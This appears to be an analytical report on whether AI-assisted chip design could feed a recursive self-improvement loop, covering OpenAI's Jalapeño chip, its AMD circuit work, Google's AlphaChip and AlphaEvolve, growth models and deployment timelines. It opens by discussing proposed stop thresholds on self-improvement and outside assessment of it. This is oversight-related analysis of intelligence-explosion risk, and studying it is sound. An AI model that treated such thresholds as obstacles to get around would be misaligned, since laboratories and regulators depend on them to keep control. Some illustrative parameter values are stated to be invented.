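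The post proposes a different measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have to stop when the horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. In May, the post estimated that a two-month horizon was about two years away.

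Models may reach the proposed two-month limit sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, which is 3.6 doublings away. At that rate, models would reach the limit about 13 months after November 2026, around the end of 2027. The proposed limit is clearer than OpenAI's but hard to test, because testing it requires paying skilled people to do tasks that take them two months. The title of METR's own report hints at this problem with the phrase "getting harder to measure".

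**Independence.** Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's hacking and biological capabilities, but none tested self-improvement. The same was true in September for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card includes outside evaluations of biology by SecureBio and of hacking by Irregular, but none of AI research. This is a serious gap, because assessing self-improvement requires a lot of judgement and OpenAI has much to gain from a model that speeds up its research.

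OpenAI has taken a step towards closing this gap. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models and their risks. Each works inside OpenAI within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

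METR had already done this kind of work at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence, so access alone does not solve the measurement problem.

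As well as access, the post calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas the assessors at OpenAI can only report what they find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has moved some way towards that position. In a September essay, Kahn reported, he supported making the laboratories' safety frameworks mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

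## How much can better chips speed up AI research?

Better chips speed up AI research by giving a laboratory more computation for the same money or electricity. The gain from OpenAI's work so far is small. Even if the whole 14% from the AMD project became extra computation on every new AI chip in the world, it would equal about 52 days of the growth the industry already gets from buying more and newer chips. Chip design would matter far more if AI did most of the research behind new chips, because progress might then keep speeding up by itself.

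### From a smaller circuit to more research

A more efficient circuit can save electricity, silicon or both. A laboratory with 100 megawatts of power for its chips can do more calculations if each one uses less energy. If the chip is smaller, the manufacturer gets more chips from each silicon disc, so each one costs less to make. The laboratory benefits from the lower cost only if the chipmaker lowers its price. AMD could keep the savings on its GPU as profit, while OpenAI keeps any savings on Jalapeño.

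The laboratory can use the extra computation to train larger models, run more experiments, or run more AI agents.

Training with more computation usually produces a more capable model, but big improvements take enormous increases. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, equates a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with a thousandfold increase in computation and algorithmic efficiency combined. An increase that large would take about 53 successive gains of 14% (1.14^53 ≈ 1,000).

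Experiments use much more of a laboratory's research computing than final training runs do. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, a figure that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The rest went to training that did not directly produce a public product's weights. Better chips therefore help researchers find better algorithms, so the chip-design loop also contributes to the software loop.

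OpenAI seems to have too few chips to test all its researchers' ideas. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI says work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. It calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and expects this limit to matter more as agents remove other limits.

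Still, 14% more computation should produce less than 14% more research. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so they will probably learn less from the extra ones. Research also depends on people's time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of research effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. If computing takes two thirds of the research budget and salaries take one third, 14% more computation raises research effort by about 9% (1.14^(2/3) ≈ 1.09). The one-third share for salaries comes from a 2024 estimate of model development costs and may be lower now.

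This method works only for modest changes. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many chips and the same staff, nobody might have time to interpret the results, or agents might be able to interpret them. Economists have tried to measure how well computing can replace researchers in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

### Why an inference chip matters for research

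OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train new models, but research agents run on inference. With more inference computing, a laboratory can run more copies of the same model at once, which Davidson and colleagues compare to hiring more researchers.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this directly with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. It replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a computer system to find how many agents the system can run at once without becoming too slow. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt. If a system supports 500 agents per megawatt, a laboratory with 10 megawatts for research agents can run 5,000 of them. A chip that was 14% more efficient would raise the number to 5,700.

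Extra agents may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish. Making each agent faster avoids some of this, because one agent working twice as fast does not have to coordinate with a second. Jalapeño's short response times could therefore matter as much for research as its efficiency, at least when agents spend most of their time writing and reasoning. A faster inference chip does not shorten the time they spend waiting for training runs.

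Demand for research agents is growing so fast that it would soon use up a 14% gain in inference. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently doubled about every month. At that pace, 14% more inference would cover less than six days of growth.

An inference chip can also free other chips for training. Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, told Axios that Jalapeño, Nvidia and AMD were all part of the computing power the company needs. Suppose OpenAI has 100 megawatts and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. If Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the GPUs it replaces, it can serve the same customers with 26.7 megawatts. The other 13.3 megawatts can run some of the replaced GPUs for research, giving research 22% more electricity.

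AI accounts for only a small part of this. Its changes to the arithmetic circuits made Jalapeño at most 11% more efficient. In the example, an 11% gain would free about 4 megawatts, giving research 6.6% more power.

### The 14% gain in proportion

Computing power grows quickly without any help from AI-designed circuits. To judge the 14%, one can therefore ask how long that growth takes to deliver the same amount. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After *t* years at this pace, it is 2.5^*t* times as large, so the time needed for a 14% increase is:

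2.5^*t* = 1.14

*t* = ln 1.14 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.131 ÷ 0.916 = 0.143 years, or about 52 days.

On 18 November, Jason Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. By that measure, the 14% is worth even less:

*t* = ln 1.14 ÷ ln 4.6 = 0.131 ÷ 1.526 = 0.086 years, or about 31 days.

The same calculation works for other measures of growth from Epoch AI.

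| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow by 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 31 days |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 44 days |
| Computing capacity, counted in 8-bit operations | 2.6-fold | 50 days |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 52 days |
| Performance per dollar of the AI chips sold | 1.49-fold | 120 days |

Capacity to run agents grew faster than computing capacity because Li's measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains. These factors multiplied capacity by about 1.8 in one year (4.6 ÷ 2.6), far more than 14%.

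The last row is the fairest comparison for a design project, because the others also include the effect of buying more chips. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). The 14% therefore equals 94 to 155 days of ordinary chip improvement. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year while total computing power rises 2.5-fold, spending must rise about 1.7-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.49), so more than half of the growth comes from spending more.

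None of these trends is steady. Epoch AI reports that computing power sold grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and that a further slowdown since then is not statistically significant. Its data include no sales of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year or so as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A new generation of Nvidia chips can thus bring several times the gain that OpenAI reports for its best AMD block.

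The 52-day estimate also depends on the 14% improvement applying to every new AI chip in the world. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, AMD belongs to a group of smaller product lines that together provided about 16% of the computing power sold. If all the chips in that group had been 14% better, the total would have risen by about 2.2%, or nine days of growth.

The 14% also applies to only one block of the chip. In the earlier example, it saved at most 0.7% of the chip's power. Even if every chip in the world had the same improvement, the gain would equal about three days of growth.

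### A single gain or a faster rate of improvement

A single gain in chip performance moves a laboratory ahead by a fixed amount of time. If chips improve by 49% a year and one redesign adds 14%, the laboratory gets chips of a given performance about 120 days earlier than it otherwise would. Five years later it is still 120 days ahead, assuming the redesign did not use up improvements that engineers would have found anyway.

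A lasting rise in the rate of improvement eventually matters more than a single gain. Suppose AI instead raises the rate from 49% to 60% a year. After one year the chips are 7% better than they would have been, less than the single gain of 14%. After two years they are 15% better, and after five years 43%.

The chip-design loop needs a lasting increase in the rate of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of chips must also help AI raise that rate again.

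OpenAI's results so far are one-time gains. They would raise the rate of improvement if its models could find a similar gain in every chip generation. That gets harder as a circuit approaches the smallest size that still does its job. If a model made the same adder 14% smaller ten times in a row, it would shrink to 22% of its original area, which is hard to imagine for a circuit engineers have studied for decades. To sustain a higher rate, the models would need to find new kinds of improvement, such as better ways for a chip to store and move data.

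### A model of the chip-design loop

Economists describe this kind of feedback with a model that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for innovation in general. For chips, it can be written as:

growth rate of *H* = *a* · *R*^λ · *H*^(−β)

- *H* is chip efficiency, the amount of computation per watt or per dollar. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year.
- *R* is research effort, the amount of work that goes into improving chips.
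- *a* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the "stepping-on-toes effect".
- β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find, or the "fishing-out effect". If β is 0.5, chips that are four times as efficient improve at half the rate, unless research effort increases.

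When people do the research, better chips do not add researchers, so growth slows as *H* rises unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the chips' efficiency doubles the number of agents, so *R* rises in proportion to *H*. Replacing *R* with *H* in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to *H*^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with *H* if λ is larger than β (λ/β above 1).

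The table shows two cases in which the first doubling of chip efficiency takes 24 months. The values of λ and β are invented.

| Doubling of chip efficiency | λ = 0.8, β = 0.4 (λ/β = 2) | λ = 0.8, β = 1.2 (λ/β = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 18 months | 32 months |
| Third | 14 months | 42 months |
| Fourth | 10 months | 55 months |

In the first case, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32, so the next doubling takes about three quarters as long. In the second case, the growth rate falls to 76% of its previous value with each doubling. The feedback still shortens the second doubling to 32 months, from the 55 it would take with constant research effort, but it isn't strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

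The same condition determines whether a single gain speeds up or slows down later progress. If AI does all the research and a redesign makes chips 14% better, the growth rate afterwards is about 5% higher in the first case (1.14^0.4 ≈ 1.05) and about 5% lower in the second (1.14^(−0.4) ≈ 0.95).

### Estimates from the history of chips

When research effort grows steadily for a long time, λ/β is the number of times chip efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, so researchers can estimate the ratio from historical data.

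Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a given area of a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase is about 4.2 doublings of research effort. Over roughly the same period, chip density doubled 25 times, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Dividing 25 by 4.2 gives a λ/β of about 6. Ideas did get harder to find, but chips improved much faster than research effort grew, so the 18-fold increase is not as bad for the chip-design loop as it sounds.

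Density is not the same as efficiency, so this is only a rough check. Davidson and colleagues use performance per dollar and reach a similar figure of about 5. They then adjust it in a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025):

1. Historical research effort includes laboratories and equipment as well as people's thinking. AI replaces only the thinking, which they assume to be 60% of the total, so the ratio falls from 5 to 3.
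2. Better chips allow a laboratory to train more capable models as well as run more of them. This roughly doubles the ratio, to 6.
3. The easiest improvements are already gone, which reduces the ratio to perhaps 4.
4. Some experts expect the current way of making chips to reach fundamental limits. Davidson and colleagues lower the ratio again for this reason, without giving a new figure, but still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

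They estimate that if AI did all the thinking, there is about a 65% chance that the loop through chip technology would accelerate by itself. Their estimate is about 50% for the software loop and about 75% for the two loops combined. These figures leave out regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress.

A probability of 65% is surprisingly low when the estimate is around 4 and anything above 1 is enough. This suggests that Davidson and colleagues seriously doubt the method as well as the numbers, and they call the companion note "a rough research note". The second adjustment is especially important because it doubles the ratio by assuming that extra training makes AI much better at chip research.

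### Reasons for doubt

The estimates cover much more than the work OpenAI's models have done. Davidson and colleagues use "chip technology" to mean all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits. Much of the historical progress came from making transistors smaller. An AI that rewrites RTL for an existing manufacturing process can't do that, so a ratio based on the whole history of chips probably overstates what circuit design can achieve alone.

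Some of this research will also be harder for AI to take over. Davidson and colleagues point out that many chip researchers learn specialised skills directly from one another, which leaves little for an AI to train on, and that hardware experiments are physical. Circuit design is an exception because software can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks that are easy to verify, and warn that this could produce a temporary "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration.

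They illustrate the problem with a two-part process in which AI improves only one part. Suppose arithmetic and memory access each take half of a chip's time on some task. If AI makes the arithmetic ten times as fast, the task runs about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the task still runs only 1.98 times as fast, because nearly all the remaining time goes to memory access. Further progress on arithmetic then barely speeds up the task until someone improves the memory.

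Thinking and physical experiments may limit each other in the same way. The 60% share for thinking assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. That is plausible for small changes, since better analysis lets researchers learn more from each test. But a million AI researchers sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Chip efficiency also has a limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current technology could improve about a hundredfold, and that a millionfold improvement may be possible before chips reach a physical limit on the energy needed for ordinary computation. A hundredfold improvement is less than seven doublings. In the accelerating case in the table, chips would reach it after about seven years, compared with 13 years if every doubling took 24 months. The seventh doubling would take less than five months, so progress would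 become very fast only shortly before it reached the limit of current technology, unless researchers had found a new technology by then.

The form of the equation is open to question. Equitable Growth finds it odd to treat steady exponential growth as normal. The 26th doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more researchers. This is a fair objection to the idea that research has become worse. It matters less for the estimate of λ/β, which depends only on how fast effort and density grew, but it is a reason not to assume that the ratio will stay the same when AI takes over and conditions change.

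Ord raises a different mathematical objection. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the one before, so the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a little over eight years. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an extreme version in 1985. If AI does the work behind Moore's law and each doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers twice as fast, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. His version uses the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 0, so no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find.

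Infinite growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely because there are practical limits to how fast anyone can produce a new generation of chips. If each trip takes some fixed minimum time, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite. This objection rules out infinite growth, but the loop could still be fast or unsafe.

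Another reason for doubt is that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and this feedback did not set off an intelligence explosion, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions. This is probably because people still did most of the research, so better chips added little to the total effort. The precedent is therefore weaker evidence about a chip industry in which AI does nearly all the thinking.

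The model could also understate the effect of better chips, because it keeps the number of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is already visible at AI companies, though they expect it to be slower than feedback through software.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition λ/β > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Today, AI does only part of it, so research effort rises more slowly than chip efficiency. Suppose doubling chip efficiency would raise total chip research effort by only 7%, because people and equipment still do most of the work. *R* is then proportional to *H*^0.1, and the condition becomes 0.1 × λ/β > 1. With a λ/β of 4, the strength of the loop is 0.4, well below the level of 1 above which it would accelerate by itself.

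The software loop also appears too weak at present to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise in ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold. They add that the effect has been growing.

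Two loops that are too weak separately can still accelerate together. According to Davidson and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and a chip-design loop of 0.4 would together reach the threshold of 1. This is one way modest help with chip design could matter more than the 14% suggests. But the 7% behind the chip figure is invented, and the true value could be close to zero. Estimating it would require knowing how much more chip research the whole industry does when it has better AI, which OpenAI's results for individual circuits do not show.

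## How long does it take for an AI-designed chip to help build the next AI?

On current plans, Jalapeño will first be used in a data centre about two and a half years after its design began, and the factory will have made most of the first large batch a year later. OpenAI's models worked on the design for about nine months of that time. Most of the rest goes to manufacturing, testing and installation, which AI has barely shortened so far. Halving the design time would therefore shorten the whole cycle by only about a fifth.

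### Jalapeño's calendar

The fullest set of dates comes from SemiAnalysis. The table combines them with the plans of OpenAI and its partner Broadcom.

| Date | Step | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and designing the chip | 0 |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's models start work on the circuits | about 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | 22 |
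| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip | 23 |
| End of 2026 | First use in data centres (planned) | 29 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the output (planned) | 41 |

The May date is an inference from SemiAnalysis's remark that OpenAI had spent three months testing real chips by late August.

OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out in November 2025, which puts the start in February 2025, roughly when the models began work on the circuits. But the project began earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom said they had been working together for 18 months, or since about April 2024. In early 2025, TechSpot cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's 40-person team would send a design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, within months. Either that design was an early version of Jalapeño, in which case much of the work came before the nine months, or OpenAI dropped it and started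 again.

The sixteen-month count is the fairer one to compare with the usual 18 to 24 months, because both start from scratch. By that count, AI could have saved two to eight months. Nine months would be at most half the usual time.

AI is only partly responsible for those two to eight months. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also credits the decade Broadcom spent developing ways to package custom AI chips, and says a company without such a partner probably could not do the same. It suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster than the first. That is a sensible test, but a second chip usually takes less time anyway because the team has done it before.

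After tape-out, the pace was more ordinary. The chips took about six months to come back, and OpenAI expects to need about seven more before the first ones serve users. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said on an earnings call on 2 September that the company had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended a month earlier (Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Those were probably samples, since SemiAnalysis reported in late August that OpenAI had only samples so far. Axios reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026.

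### How many AI models came out in the meantime?

The models that began work on Jalapeño in early 2025 were GPT-4o or o3-mini. By December 2026, before the chip had entered regular service, OpenAI had released seven newer models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), not counting several smaller releases.

Version numbers measure progress poorly, so this section defines a generation by the Preparedness Framework's example, the step from o1 to o3, which took about 19 weeks. The 22 months from February 2025 to December 2026 contain five such periods. A model that improves a chip is therefore about five generations behind the newest models when the chip goes into use, even if progress doesn't speed up.

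OpenAI's chips have not yet completed one cycle of the loop, which would require AI running on Jalapeño to help design a later chip. OpenAI's second chip was already approaching tape-out in September 2026, when Jalapeño existed only as laboratory samples. Those samples ran a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, but a few test systems cannot have done much of the design work on the second chip. The models that helped with that chip ran almost entirely on other companies' hardware, mostly Nvidia's.

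The third chip is the first whose design could benefit substantially from Jalapeño. OpenAI described it in August as "taking shape", so much of its detailed design may take place in 2027, when Jalapeño will be running in data centres. If the second chip reaches tape-out at the end of 2026 and the third a year later, and the third then needs the same 13 months as Jalapeño to enter service, it would be in use in early 2029. The full cycle, from the models' first work on Jalapeño to the use of a chip that Jalapeño helped to design, would have taken about four years.

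### The AMD design

AMD's chip could take less time because OpenAI's models improved a GPU that AMD's engineers had already designed. The work took less than five months, and by November 2026 some of the changes were in a chip design that AMD had recently sent to the factory. If AMD also needs 13 months from tape-out to first use, the new circuits will go into use in late 2027, about a year and a half after the project began.

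AMD may be faster than that, because it has sold data-centre GPUs for years and already has software for them, whereas OpenAI had to write all of Jalapeño's software from scratch. But changes that AMD has so far only added to its production design files must wait for a later tape-out.

The first AMD GPUs in the companies' 6-gigawatt agreement almost certainly will not contain any of OpenAI's changes. AMD said in July 2026 that OpenAI had been using AMD's new Helios systems for several months and would begin deploying them in the second half of the year. Helios contains the MI455X GPU, so AMD must have finished designing that GPU well before the changes were ready. The next generation, the MI500, is more likely to contain them because AMD was still designing it in July.

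METR found that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will have grown about twelvefold in the 13 months between the AMD circuits' tape-out and their entry into service (2^(13/3.6) ≈ 12).

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google began using AI to design its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), before OpenAI had a chip. Its AlphaChip system does part of the physical layout by placing macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, inside a block of the chip. Their positions determine how long the wires between them are, and longer wires delay signals and use more power.

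AlphaChip learned through reinforcement learning to place macros on a grid, one at a time. After it places the last one, ordinary software adds the small standard cells around them, and a program scores the result by estimated wire length and crowding. AlphaChip adjusts its choices to raise the score. It also trains on older blocks before starting a new one.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) reported that its method produced, in under six hours, layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, a job that could take engineers months. Google later reported that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU. The wires in those blocks were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in layouts by Google's engineers.

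Other researchers doubted the comparison. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method as best they could from the paper and Google's published code. In their tests, a commercial program and simulated annealing often did better. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps mainly those that improve it. Kahng had written an admiring commentary for *Nature* when the original paper appeared, and the journal retracted the commentary in 2023. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked for Synopsys, argued that Google had left out details needed to reproduce its results.

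*Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum by its authors in September 2024. Two months later, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected mainly that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice on older blocks, even though the method was designed to learn from experience. They added that the critics had used far less computing power, stopped training too early, and tested the system on circuits for much older manufacturing processes.

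These serious flaws make the attempted reproduction weak evidence that AlphaChip fails on Google's chips. But Google's evidence is also incomplete, because outsiders cannot test its confidential TPU blocks. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not whether another program with the same computing power would have done equally well.

The dispute matters more for estimating the size of the gain than the length of the loop. AlphaChip cut one step from weeks or months to hours, but customers couldn't use a TPU v5e until 2023, about three years after Google's researchers first described the method. Google announced TPU generations in May 2021, August 2023, May 2024 and April 2025, so the gaps were shorter after 2023. AI-made layouts may have helped a little, but Google was also spending far more on AI chips by then.

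### AlphaEvolve's two routes

AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, allows a direct comparison of hardware and software gains. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Novikov and colleagues applied it to both a TPU circuit and the software that trains Gemini (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

AlphaEvolve rewrote the code of an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised, removing bits that the calculation did not need. The engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues reported that the ordinary synthesis software found the same saving by itself later in the design process, so the finished chip may be no better than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

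In software, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit the chip. This made the kernels (the programs that run these multiplications) 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies the kernels took up about 5% of training time, because running that 5% 1.23 times as fast saves about 1% of the total. AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

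A 1% saving shortens a hundred-day training run by only a day. But Google could use the new kernels on chips it already had, and they sped up training for the same family of models that found them. Google couldn't use the circuit until it made a new TPU. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i, one of Google's next chips, only in the summer of 2026, more than a year after Google announced AlphaEvolve.

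In August 2026, SemiAnalysis saw software changes more than double Jalapeño's output at some settings in less than two weeks. A revised version of the chip, called B0, was expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, but it was still in the factory nine months after the first tape-out.

Google's chips have also come closest to completing the loop. AlphaChip placed blocks in Trillium, Google used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.0 powered AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit for a later TPU. This took about five years, counting from the first description of AlphaChip in 2020. The loop was very weak, though, because slightly shorter wires in 25 blocks can hardly have contributed to Gemini's abilities, and the new circuit may have added nothing to the next chip.

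### What AI shortens, and what still takes as long

AI saves the most time in work that consists of running design software over and over. Futurum Group quotes a talk in which OpenAI's Richard Ho said each engineer can start hundreds of agents in the evening. Overnight, they verify circuits, fix signals that arrive too late and look for ways to save chip area. Other AI systems read the logs, identify what went wrong and adjust the settings for the next attempt. A human team would wait until morning to look at the same results, losing a day on every round.

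Verification may save even more time after tape-out than before it, because correcting a serious mistake can require another manufacturing run, which would take about six months at Jalapeño's pace. An AI that catches one such mistake before tape-out saves as much time as one that shortens a sixteen-month design by more than a third.

AI can also write a chip's software while the factory is making the chip. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's speed to within 5%, so its agents can test programs before the chip exists. This leaves less work for the months between the first samples and regular use. OpenAI must still test how reliably the systems run, and plans to collect that data with its data-centre partners until January 2027.

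The physical steps are much harder to speed up. Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. A rack with 128 of the chips and its companion rack of ordinary processors need about 160 kilowatts together, so 1.3 gigawatts is enough for roughly a million chips. The numbers of parts follow from that:

- **Silicon.** Jalapeño's main piece of silicon measures about 840 square millimetres, almost the largest that current machines can print in one piece. Only about 60 fit on a standard silicon disc, so a million chips require at least 17,000 discs, and more once TSMC has thrown out the defective ones.
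- **Memory.** Each chip has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory around it, which makes six million stacks. Nvidia, AMD and Google need similar memory for their own chips.
- **Packaging.** TSMC has to join the silicon and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. Futurum Group calls this the industry's main bottleneck and thinks it could hold back deployment more than design ever did.
- **Buildings and power.** Each site needs a finished building, cooling and a connection to the grid. According to SemiAnalysis, grid connections repeatedly take longer than the hardware or the construction, which is why some companies build gas turbines beside their data centres.

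Tan's comments on the September call suggest that buildings and power are now as much of a limit as the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Tan told analysts, "We can ship significantly more," then asked whether customers could deploy the chips in time. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips and related parts in two years, but Tan said customers would not necessarily have all of them running by then. Shortages of memory, which Broadcom does not sell, can also delay customers.

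More design work can't remove these limits quickly. Broadcom is opening a plant in Singapore to make substrates, the boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the system, but doesn't expect it to help until 2027. Better AI could make factories more productive or improve construction planning, but none of these companies has credited AI with shortening production or construction times.

Raising money also takes time. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, have set up a scheme to finance computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first instalment was $35 billion, for one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity.

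### What would halving the design time do?

The table uses Jalapeño's timeline to estimate how much shorter the whole cycle would be if design were faster but the later stages took as long as before.

| Stage | Jalapeño | Design time halved | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to tape-out | 16 months | 8 months | 0 months |
| Tape-out to first samples | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| First samples to first use | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
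| First use to most of the output | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Total** | **41 months** | **33 months** | **25 months** |

Halving the design time shortens the cycle by 20%. Even if an AI designed a perfect chip in an afternoon, the cycle would shorten by only 39%. Halving the design time cuts the time to first use, which leaves out the last row, by 28%, from 29 months to 21. By OpenAI's count, design takes nine months, so halving it would save only four and a half.

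The instant-design column is also a rough estimate of the minimum time per trip that Ord's argument against infinite growth relies on. To get below about two years, a company would have to speed up factories and construction. Some of the 25 months came from OpenAI being new to making chips rather than from physical limits, and a company with suppliers and software in place could probably increase production faster.

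Still, if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, a laboratory that receives every chip eight months earlier will at any given time have chips with about 30% more performance per dollar (1.49^(8/12) ≈ 1.30). That is more than twice the 14% gain from OpenAI's best AMD block, and it applies to the whole chip. AI may therefore matter more for speeding up chip design than for shrinking circuits.

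The 30% figure is probably too high, because a faster design team may have to wait for other parts. Jalapeño is one of the first chips to use HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, which provides much of its speed. If OpenAI had finished the design eight months earlier, it might have had to use older memory or wait for HBM4. The gain also comes only once, unless each new generation of AI shortens the design time again.

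### More frequent and more specialised chips

The table shows how long one chip takes, but a company can work on several at once. OpenAI had its second chip close to tape-out and a third in development before the first was in service. If a team needs eight months per design instead of sixteen, it could finish twice as many designs in the same period, although each chip would reach most users only a fifth sooner, after more than two years.

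The best argument that the loop could become faster than Jalapeño's schedule suggests is that companies could release new chips more often. Each new design can include whatever the latest models have found, so less time passes between a finding and the next tape-out. Some companies are already moving in this direction. Broadcom plans to deliver three generations of Meta's own AI chip between September 2026 and the end of 2027, and says OpenAI could deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028.

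Twice as many chip designs would not mean twice the progress, though. Much of the improvement between generations comes from better manufacturing processes and memory, which arrive on the suppliers' schedules. A new design that uses the same process and memory as the last can improve only in its circuits and architecture. Jalapeño's B0 version suggests that such improvements can still be worthwhile, since it gained about 25% in efficiency within a year of the first version. Each new design also needs its own testing, software and masks, and the masks cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes.

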